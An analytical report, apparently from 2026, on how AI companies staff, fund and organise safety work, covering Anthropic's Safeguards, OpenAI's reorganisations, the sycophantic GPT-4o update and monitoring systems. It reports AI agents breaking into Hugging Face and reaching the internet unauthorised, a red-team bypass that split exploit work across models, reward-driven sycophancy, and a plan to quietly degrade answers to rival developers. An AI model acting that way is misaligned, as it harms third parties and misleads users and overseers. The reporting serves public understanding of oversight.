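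Banks, law firms and drug companies objected that they handle confidential information, and OpenAI saw an opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect misuse across related interactions without keeping the customer's data. The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

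Anthropic responded in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under the planned system, customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, under their encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data storage.

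The arrangement suits a bank whose password has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It should work less well if the people misusing Claude are the customer's own managers, who might also receive the warning. Anthropic has given up some of its ability to investigate to keep customers who would otherwise have gone without its best models.

### If other models have no filters

Even if Anthropic's weapons filters worked perfectly, an attacker could still use another company's model. A critic made this argument in the comments on *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post by the new head of Safeguards. The critic thought most of the risk of misuse through companies' services came from models other than Anthropic's. Attackers could also steal a model or download one with open weights, and run it without any company monitoring them. The critic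 estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best models, and thought most people qualified for the job would do more good working on misaligned AI.

This objection is much weaker for product safety work. An attacker has a strong reason to try other companies' models, but someone in distress usually talks to the chatbot they already use, so a better reply from Claude helps that person whatever other companies do.

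A test of Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards partly supports the critic. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws. Fable never produced a complete working exploit alone, but in four sessions the testers got one by giving Fable harmless-looking pieces of the job and a weaker model the dangerous steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable. If so, the safeguards held but didn't prevent an attack that other models could already carry out.

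The filters matter most when Claude can do something that no unguarded model can. The critic estimates that they would delay attackers' access to each new ability by 6 to 12 months. This delay is valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair flaws, but probably less valuable in biology, where new defences take longer to build.

Anthropic shares some of the critic's worry about other developers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's concern about speeding up rivals that may lack "commensurate safeguards". Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 quietly less helpful to people developing advanced language models. Researchers protested that they could no longer trust the model's answers, and within about a day Anthropic agreed to openly switch such requests to Opus instead.

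The head of Safeguards replied to the critic that good practice spreads. He said Anthropic's actions had "meaningfully influenced" him when he worked on similar problems at Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic would continue to publish its safeguards research. Another commenter thought the best reason for the work was that its methods could help control misaligned models, but would still send most people with that aim to Anthropic's alignment team.

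His testimony is direct evidence that one company can influence another, but he was recruiting at the time. OpenAI's protections for Astra are similar, perhaps through imitation or perhaps because any company would build them that way. Rivals can also push each other towards less surveillance. Anthropic's 30-day rule did not become the industry standard, and within three months Anthropic was offering eligible customers an exemption. It had designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's competing system was probably not the only reason for the change.

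## How the teams are organised and how effort is divided

Anthropic divides its safety work among at least three groups, of which Safeguards is closest to the products. In an account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says its research teams investigate risks that may come later, such as AI that carries out AI research by itself. Those teams include the Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and Samuel Marks leads scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise models more capable than themselves.

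Anthropic divides the work among these groups more by whether a risk is present or future than by how large the harm is, so the groups don't match the two tracks. Safeguards handles people who ask Claude for help with nerve gas today as well as people who ask about suicide. A model that might one day speed up its own development is mainly a matter for the researchers.

At Google DeepMind, internal councils on safety, responsibility and compliance make the decisions under the frontier safety framework. Some staff study manipulation, which is treated both as a harm in current products and as a potentially extremely dangerous capability. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a steep fall in the company's publications between 2023 and 2024, and partly attributes it to the company's shift from pure research towards products such as Gemini.

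Microsoft and Meta also do some work on both harms in current products and extremely dangerous capabilities. Microsoft staff have published lessons from red-teaming 100 generative AI products. Meta has a frontier safety framework and sets the rules for its chatbots. It loosened those rules to allow explicit romantic role-play, even though a rival, Character.ai, was facing lawsuits over teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to its bots.

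### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has moved its safety staff around so often that any description of its teams needs a date.

| Date | Change | Where the people or the work went |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI replaces its trust and safety division | Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | Other teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolves AGI Readiness | Other departments |
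| April 2025 | OpenAI confirms that its head of Preparedness has stepped down | Several teams, with governance under the Safety Advisory Group |
| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolves Mission Alignment | Other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merges safety with research | One vice-president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI divides Preparedness work by subject, but denies disbanding the team | Senior staff, who report to the head of safety |

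The 2023 change most affected product safety, which internet companies usually call "trust and safety". OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, had stepped down in July. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), citing a report by The Information, says OpenAI stopped looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams. Two of these, Superalignment and Preparedness, already existed by then, so the third, Safety Systems, presumably inherited most of the division's daily work.

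The three teams that OpenAI dissolved between May 2024 and February 2026 had other jobs. Superalignment studied how to control future systems smarter than people. AGI Readiness worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI, partly because of limits on what he could publish.

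OpenAI's Mission Alignment team promoted the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. The team had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and has since left.

Judging by their stated jobs, none of these teams counted distressed ChatGPT users or ran OpenAI's tests for weapons skills. Their closure is evidence about OpenAI's interest in long-term questions, but it doesn't show that the company cut its work on current harms or its tests for dangerous capabilities. Some Superalignment staff moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

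The July 2026 merger affected both tracks. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left the company. His work had included both alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities. WIRED reported that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment and took on safety as well. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. In a memo, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner. According to *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, from the technology news site TNW, he wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

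More people were leaving at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed for less than a year. It also cited a WIRED report that the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

### The promise of 20 percent

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment safety research team in July 2023, it promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work over the next four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to that much.

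OpenAI's Superalignment team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for more, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power held up its more ambitious ideas.

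According to one source, nobody told the team whether OpenAI's promise of computing power meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. When the team closed after about ten months, it was due about 4 percent if the promise meant 5 percent a year, and almost nothing if OpenAI had planned to supply most of the computing power at the end. The team received far less than 20 percent, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

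The refusals are stronger evidence, because a company that intended to give the team a fifth of its computing power would have had little reason to keep denying its requests for more while the team had far less than that.

The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply had then tripled, the promised amount would have been less than 7 percent of the new total.

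Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had complained publicly about a lack of computing power when he resigned. The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence, while another said the team had struggled from the beginning.

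After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out an approach that emphasised testing models under development much more than theorising about future ones. Although this should have favoured Preparedness, OpenAI moved the team's head, Madry, to work on AI reasoning two months later.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

Madry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and joined a healthcare team as a self-described intern. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The spokesperson said that Agarwal was chairing the Safety Advisory Group for a one-year term and was in effect running all the governance work.

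In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $550,000 a year. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the job was to lead and carry out the technical strategy behind the Preparedness Framework. Altman's description of the work mentioned hacking, biology and systems that can improve themselves (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he ran the team for about five months.

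The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for hacking, a change OpenAI called streamlining.

OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and TNW added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that they all reported to Jain. The FT had not withdrawn its report.

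In both accounts, OpenAI continues the work and divides it by subject. The accounts differ on whether the people doing it still make up a team, but OpenAI may be using "team" loosely, since it had already described the work as spread over several teams in April 2025.

Scandinaro's move is a clearer change because he now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, which was only part of his old job. The spokesperson did not name anyone whose whole job was to judge catastrophic risk across every subject. Jain oversees all the subjects, but she also runs Safety Systems, which originally worked on the safety of current products.

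The tests continued after the team's supposed disbanding. About a month later, on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

In November, OpenAI described its safety work by stage. During research, staff keep models in sandboxes. Once employees start using the models, staff test their alignment and monitor them closely. Once customers start using them, staff protect against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. That month OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. This kind of work is hard to assign to one track, because the same system could be used to stop an agent that is attacking a stranger's website and one that is trying to escape.

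### A separate team or one inside research

A safety team inside the research department reports to someone who also wants the next model finished. Critics think this arrangement gives the team less power to delay or block a product.

A separate team with a named head also gives regulators, journalists and the company's own staff someone to question if a released model turns out to be dangerous. They can ask what the team found and whom it told. Even employees may need someone to ask. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it.

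But a separate team may learn about a problem late and have little say in how to fix it. TNW points out that a central team can file warnings that nobody acts on, because the people who write the assessments aren't the people building the model. If testers find halfway through training that a model is becoming very good at hacking, researchers can still change the training or strengthen the sandbox. If they find it a week before launch, the company can do little except delay the release or add filters.

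OpenAI's history doesn't clearly favour either arrangement. Superalignment was a separate team with a cofounder in charge, and it still couldn't get enough computing power. The researchers who wanted ChatGPT to suggest breaks to heavy users weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and for months nothing happened. Both groups lacked influence over other people's decisions, and making them more independent would not obviously have helped.

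The slowdown over Astra came after safety had moved under research, so the new structure can evidently delay a model. But that is only one case, and an unusual one, because OpenAI had just had to explain the Hugging Face break-in and would have been embarrassed to ignore another warning about hacking.

The company's leaders make the final decision under either arrangement, so the testers have no veto. But a separate team can make a warning harder to ignore, especially if people outside the company will hear about it. This probably matters more than whether the team's manager reports to the head of research.

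A company could therefore put its own testers close to the researchers and rely on outsiders for some of the independence. OpenAI began to try this in November 2026 with its embedded assessments. It set up a secure on-site workspace for outside assessors, and its conflict-of-interest rules include cooling-off periods. The assessors can't order a delay either, but they have their own reputations to protect, and an internal reorganisation can't reassign them.

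### Counting people

Companies publish no full budget for either kind of safety work, and the public head counts are scattered and mostly old.

| Date | Group | People | Who is missing from the count |
|---|---|---:|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness | 4 | People in other teams who helped with tests |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | about 25 | Staff on both tracks, and researchers who had already left |
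| August 2024 | OpenAI, AGI safety | about 16 | Staff working on current models |
| 2025 | Anthropic, Safeguards Research Team | 10 | The rest of Safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 7 | Staff on both tracks |

In late 2023, OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. OpenAI's Preparedness team had four people, about 0.5 percent of the company. The company's other two safety teams had about 15 to 20 members each, so the three teams together had about 34 to 44 people, or 4 to 6 percent of employees.

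The August 2024 figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He had quit in April, so he presumably learned of many of the later departures second-hand. He said people were "sort of individually giving up", without coordinating.

Kokotajlo was describing one kind of safety work. Goldman notes that other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models, and their number could have grown while Kokotajlo's group shrank. AGI safety researchers had also developed some of the most effective ways to stop current models from using racist language, writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons, so someone who improves a model's refusals could reasonably count towards both tracks.

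The Anthropic figure covers only a research group, whose ten members Anthropic named when it announced the team. That list is now out of date. The team's leader, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", according to The State of AI, a news site.

Most of the headcounts are for people who worked on risks from future systems. Journalists wrote about these teams when they closed or when well-known members resigned, and the articles often included a headcount. Journalists have written less about the people who write usage policies or review flagged conversations. The largest figure for product safety is the hundreds of contractors OpenAI was hiring in 2026 to rate ChatGPT's replies. They aren't employees, and much of their work is general product improvement. Product safety is far larger than any team in the table if all of these contractors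 are counted, but without them there are hardly any public figures for it.

The number of people needed also depends on the method. Once built, a classifier can check millions of conversations with little further staff time, whereas each uplift trial needs new participants and graders. A company could therefore have more people working on extreme dangers and still check far more conversations for ordinary harms.

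### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic had to describe its business to investors when it went public in November 2026. The cover pages of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) present safety as part of the company's legal structure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

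Under the prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company formed by Anthropic's cofounders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders.

These rules affect who could order a delay, but not how many people test for self-harm or weapons skills. Mowshowitz (2026) read the version filed in October and wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like a good governance body, though not an AI safety body. By his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

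He also thought Anthropic played down the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He said the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so the tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic does internally.

A figure for safety spending would be hard to interpret without a clear definition of what counts. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and 1 percent of that would be $8 billion. Whether Anthropic spends 1 percent on safety could depend on whether it counts the computing power that runs its weapons classifiers. The classifiers now use far less computing power than the first version did, so if the budget included them, safety spending could fall while the protection improved.

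### Counting papers

Published research is easier to count than staff or money. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. The sample did not include xAI. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI already in use.

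An AI model did the first part of the sorting, using titles and abstracts. It picked out the papers about safety and reliability, then put each into one of eight categories, such as model alignment or ethics and bias. The model was OpenAI's o3-mini according to the main text, but GPT-4o mini according to a note to one of the charts. Ninety-two papers had no abstract.

The 4 percent comes from a separate keyword search. For behavioural risks, for example, the researchers searched for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward-hacking", which means getting a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted. They also adjusted for shared authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. After this adjustment, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers matched the keywords.

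| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial uses | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The 1,527 papers are everything the companies published on generative AI, and only 16 percent of them, or about 244, were about safety and reliability. The 4 percent is therefore a share of all those papers, not just the safety papers.

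Some of the 67 matching papers weren't about safety either, since an article on financial forecasting would match the word "financial". The percentages in the last column of the table allow a rough correction. They seem to cover universities and companies together, but if they also hold for the companies alone, about 32 of the matching papers were safety research. That would be about 13 percent of the companies' safety papers, three times the published figure.

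The keyword list also misses much of product safety work because it has no terms for suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, child abuse or emotional reliance. A paper on how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager would count only if its title or abstract contained a word on the list, such as "clinician".

Universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation and nearly six times as many on medicine. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, the companies published almost as many as universities. Companies seem more willing to publish on failures that make a product less useful than on failures that could harm the people who rely on it. This fits the commercial explanation Strauss and colleagues give, although they also blame a preoccupation with existential risk.

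Yet only 6 percent of the universities' papers matched the keywords, even though universities don't sell chatbots. Their researchers rarely see real conversations, which may be why they write so little about products in use. The companies have these conversations but also have reasons to keep their findings private. A spammer could use a detailed paper on fraud detection to avoid getting caught, and someone suing the company could quote its research on harmed users. Strauss and colleagues call this secrecy an economically rational response to lawsuits and competition.

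The study found only four papers on moderation and filtering. This is a poor measure of how much effort companies put into that work, because engineers can spend years on it without publishing a paper. OpenAI, for example, has filtered its models' output since GPT-3.

The count also omits much of the work on dangerous-capability evaluation, because the researchers excluded system cards, where companies report many of those tests. They didn't collect papers from Meta's own website. They also noticed that their data seemed to lack the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI papers they included. Their citation totals are therefore an even less reliable guide to a company's priorities than their paper counts.

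The study divides research into work done before release and work on products in use, which doesn't match the two tracks. For example, companies train a chatbot before release to respond well to distress, although the purpose is to help ordinary users, and monitoring after release for someone who is building a weapon might prevent a catastrophe. The study's division is also hard to apply. When the researchers had two AI models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, the share that dealt substantively with products in use was somewhere between 15 and 35 percent. The share was about the same for universities and companies.

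The paper count is much better evidence of what outsiders could learn. By March 2025, only the companies had access to most records of how people used their chatbots, and they had published very little research on persuasion, addiction or emotional attachment. The study found six company papers on behavioural risks and none from either group on addiction or forming relationships. OpenAI's estimates of distressed users and Anthropic's study of personal guidance have since made some of that information public, but both companies chose what to measure and release.

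## What each track competes for before and after a release

Staff on both tracks need time before a launch, specialists, computing power, access to users' conversations, a way to delay a release and executives' attention. The people who build and sell the product want most of the same things. Nearly all the public evidence about who gets them comes from OpenAI, and much of it dates from times when something had gone wrong, so it may be a poor guide to an ordinary month at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

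### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in 2022 to help develop products and became head of ChatGPT in 2025. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial, because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

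Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They then compared these in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. A version called HH internally was the clear favourite. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

Before the full release, HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not require new versions to pass a test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI released HH anyway and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April.

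Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

That earlier version, called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI still returned hundreds of millions of people to GG because it was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

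The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH can't explain most of these cases, because it was the default for only a few days and executives had been receiving strange emails from users since March. The reported cases don't show how many of these people would have fallen ill without a chatbot. OpenAI had no count of its own because its investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, not distress.

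### OpenAI's account and the Times' account

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how the training went wrong. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

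Giving users' ratings more weight can be enough to make a flattering reply beat an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10 percent of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. Raising their weight to 40 percent, with the same scores, makes the flattering reply win by 0.72 to 0.64.

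OpenAI and the Times agree that staff had doubts and that the company went ahead because of the A/B test, but they differ on some details.

| | OpenAI | The Times |
|---|---|---|
| What staff noticed | Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing | Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
| Why OpenAI released it | Users who tried it liked it | Users liked it and came back more often |
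| What OpenAI restored | A version with "more balanced responses" | A version that was also sycophantic |

Both accounts of what staff noticed could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. A complaint in a chat channel is easy to overrule when the other side has numbers. The Times' account of the rollback is more informative, since GG may well have been more balanced than HH and still too flattering.

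OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". It also admitted that its reviews of general model behaviour had been less robust and formal than its reviews of the safety risks it already tracked.

The A/B test was small, but its use of return visits was a more serious flaw. In that data, a user who comes back for hours every day while becoming more delusional looks like a very satisfied customer. Adding testers would not have fixed this, because someone had to look at the conversations to tell the difference.

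### The study with M.I.T. and the missing break reminder

OpenAI had some earlier evidence about heavy users. In May 2024 it introduced a voice mode that sighed and paused for breath. Outside testers thanked it more often than they thanked the text version, and when testing ended they said "I'll miss you". This prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected people's emotional well-being.

The company's safety researchers worked with a team at M.I.T. that studied how people interact with computers. That autumn they analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. Using voice made no difference to the outcomes, though the researchers had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy users' conversations had more emotional content, and some included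 pet names or discussions of whether AI is conscious.

This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, the chatbot may make them lonelier, or both. Still, the result led the researchers to propose the break reminder that Hill and Valentino-DeVries say stalled for months.

Colleagues who called the study too small had a point. If 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI later estimated, a random group of 981 people would include fewer than one such person on average, and about half of such groups would include none. That justified studying more people or searching real conversations, but it was a poor reason to reject a pop-up that costs almost nothing. An effective reminder would also have reduced the time people spent with ChatGPT. The Times' sources don't give this as the reason the idea stalled, but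 it probably weakened the researchers' case with a team that was watching usage.

### Days before launch

The two tracks rarely compete with each other for testing time, because one group can test hacking while another tests how the model talks about suicide. The launch date limits how long both groups can test.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous", suggested that it wasn't very fair to describe the testing as reduced, and pointed to the new Preparedness Framework. The spokesperson did not give a number of days. A company can shorten its schedule without testing less if it automates more of the work, but some tests are hard to speed up. In Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial, participants had up to two days to write their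 plans, and staff had to recruit them beforehand and get the plans graded afterwards.

OpenAI had also narrowed what it promised to test. Adler said he was happy overall to see an updated framework, but objected that it quietly dropped an earlier promise to test versions of a model that OpenAI had trained further in risky subjects such as bioengineering. These versions better show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, but they take time to make.

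The safety reports were also late or missing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that it wasn't a frontier model, and published the report on its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the best model available, but had not yet published a safety report on it. This suggests that both companies were unwilling to delay a product that spring to finish its safety report, though it doesn't show how good the tests were.

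The GPT-4o update later that month was a different kind of release, since OpenAI reserves its tests for catastrophic risks for models that might be at the frontier. There is no sign that those tests took time away from the checks on the update. The problem was the pace of releases. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks, and a month-long study like the one with M.I.T. would have taken up over 40 percent of that interval. Product safety staff who want to study slow effects such as dependence will therefore usually have to do so after release, or persuade the company to release less often.

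Anthropic faced a similar choice with Fable 5, but on the dangerous-capabilities track. It launched the model on schedule with a crude biology classifier, which kept the protection against weapons but made the model less useful to biologists.

### Specialist staff

The tracks hardly compete for the most specialised staff, because a virologist can't easily fill in for a psychiatrist. They are more likely to compete for people whose skills suit either kind of work, such as engineers who build classifiers, investigators who trace accounts, and managers.

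Johannes Heidecke was one of the managers responsible for both protecting vulnerable users and testing for dangerous capabilities. In June 2025 he gave a talk inside OpenAI about Safety Systems' work for vulnerable users, and employees later approached him at lunch to tell him what relatives and friends had experienced. Time he spent on one kind of work presumably left less for the other, although no published account describes him or anyone else having to drop one for the other.

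Most known moves by safety staff have been to other kinds of work or to rival companies. When OpenAI's first two heads of Preparedness left the job, one went to work on AI reasoning and the other on healthcare products; neither moved to product safety. John Schulman, a cofounder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Lilian Weng, a safety leader, left that November and later joined a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. OpenAI had meanwhile hired thousands of people, many from companies whose business depends on holding users' attention. Safety staff on both tracks had to work with, and sometimes argue against, this much larger group with different habits.

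An emergency could cause more direct competition. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the people investigating would otherwise have been looking into fraud or threats by users, the review took staff time from product safety. It isn't clear from OpenAI's public statements who those people were.

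### Computing power

Jan Leike's complaint is the best-known evidence about computing power. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he said his team had been short of it and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time".

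Leike's team, Superalignment, did alignment research on future systems, so strictly it belonged to neither track. Anonymous sources said managers turned down the team's requests for computing power, which supports his claim of a shortage, but they didn't say who got it instead. Leike himself blamed products, and nobody has suggested that the computing power went to self-harm filters.

Product safety would have had little use for more computing, because checking a conversation takes far less of it than training a large model. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers add only about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude, and a self-harm classifier of similar design should add about the same.

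Monitoring models in development takes more computing power. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces, and suspicious cases go to increasingly powerful AI investigators. If the monitored work made up a quarter of the company's computing, monitoring would add 5 percent to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring, so the company has to pay for it itself.

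Computing power was short on the product side too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because existing subscribers were using Astra so heavily. The monitoring probably wasn't the cause, but a company that is turning away paying customers has reason to question anything else that uses its chips.

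OpenAI did give safety priority in one respect that summer. After the break-in, it had to move its research to more secure systems job by job, and it said it was moving safety and alignment work first, whereas Leike's team had earlier waited in the ordinary queue.

### Access to user data

Unlike the other scarce resources, user data isn't depleted by use, so both tracks can draw on it. At Anthropic, a classifier for weapons and a classifier for distress check the same conversations. Before release, there are no customer conversations with the new model to share, and the people testing for weapons skills need few such conversations.

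In 2025 the obstacle at OpenAI was that it had not yet begun searching conversations for signs of distress. It was already collecting users' ratings, training GPT-4o on them, and tracking how often people returned. The company therefore used data from its users to improve the product, as it then understood improvement, before anyone used their data to find out whether the product was hurting them.

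Customers' demands for privacy can weaken both tracks. If a company promises never to look at conversations, it won't notice when a user is in danger. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 was meant to catch skilled attackers, but within three months the company was offering exemptions to businesses that objected. Ordinary users have less bargaining power, and OpenAI's contractors read some of their conversations to improve ChatGPT's replies.

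### The power to delay a release

According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The company's leaders make the decisions, which a board committee oversees. A former senior employee told Obsolete that by the time Madry left Preparedness in 2024, he was the only person in a safety job who was "empowered at all". That is one person's opinion, but a formal process is more effective when someone powerful supports it.

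In April 2025, OpenAI's product safety work had no formal process for problems like sycophancy. OpenAI says the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff also tested answers about suicide and health, but they used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release. Research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. In May, the company promised to treat problems like these as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

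Product safety staff can still address harms after release, because the company can withdraw a version, as OpenAI did with HH. Staff who test for extremely dangerous capabilities can't rely on withdrawal, and in 2026 OpenAI began stopping work earlier.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI held back |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July 2026 | A model trained for long tasks failed in ways that tests had missed | Employees' access to that model |
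| July and August | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and Astra looked dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run, which was still on hold on 18 August |
| September | An agent in training reached the public internet | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models, until 1 October |
| 28 September | Researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's release |

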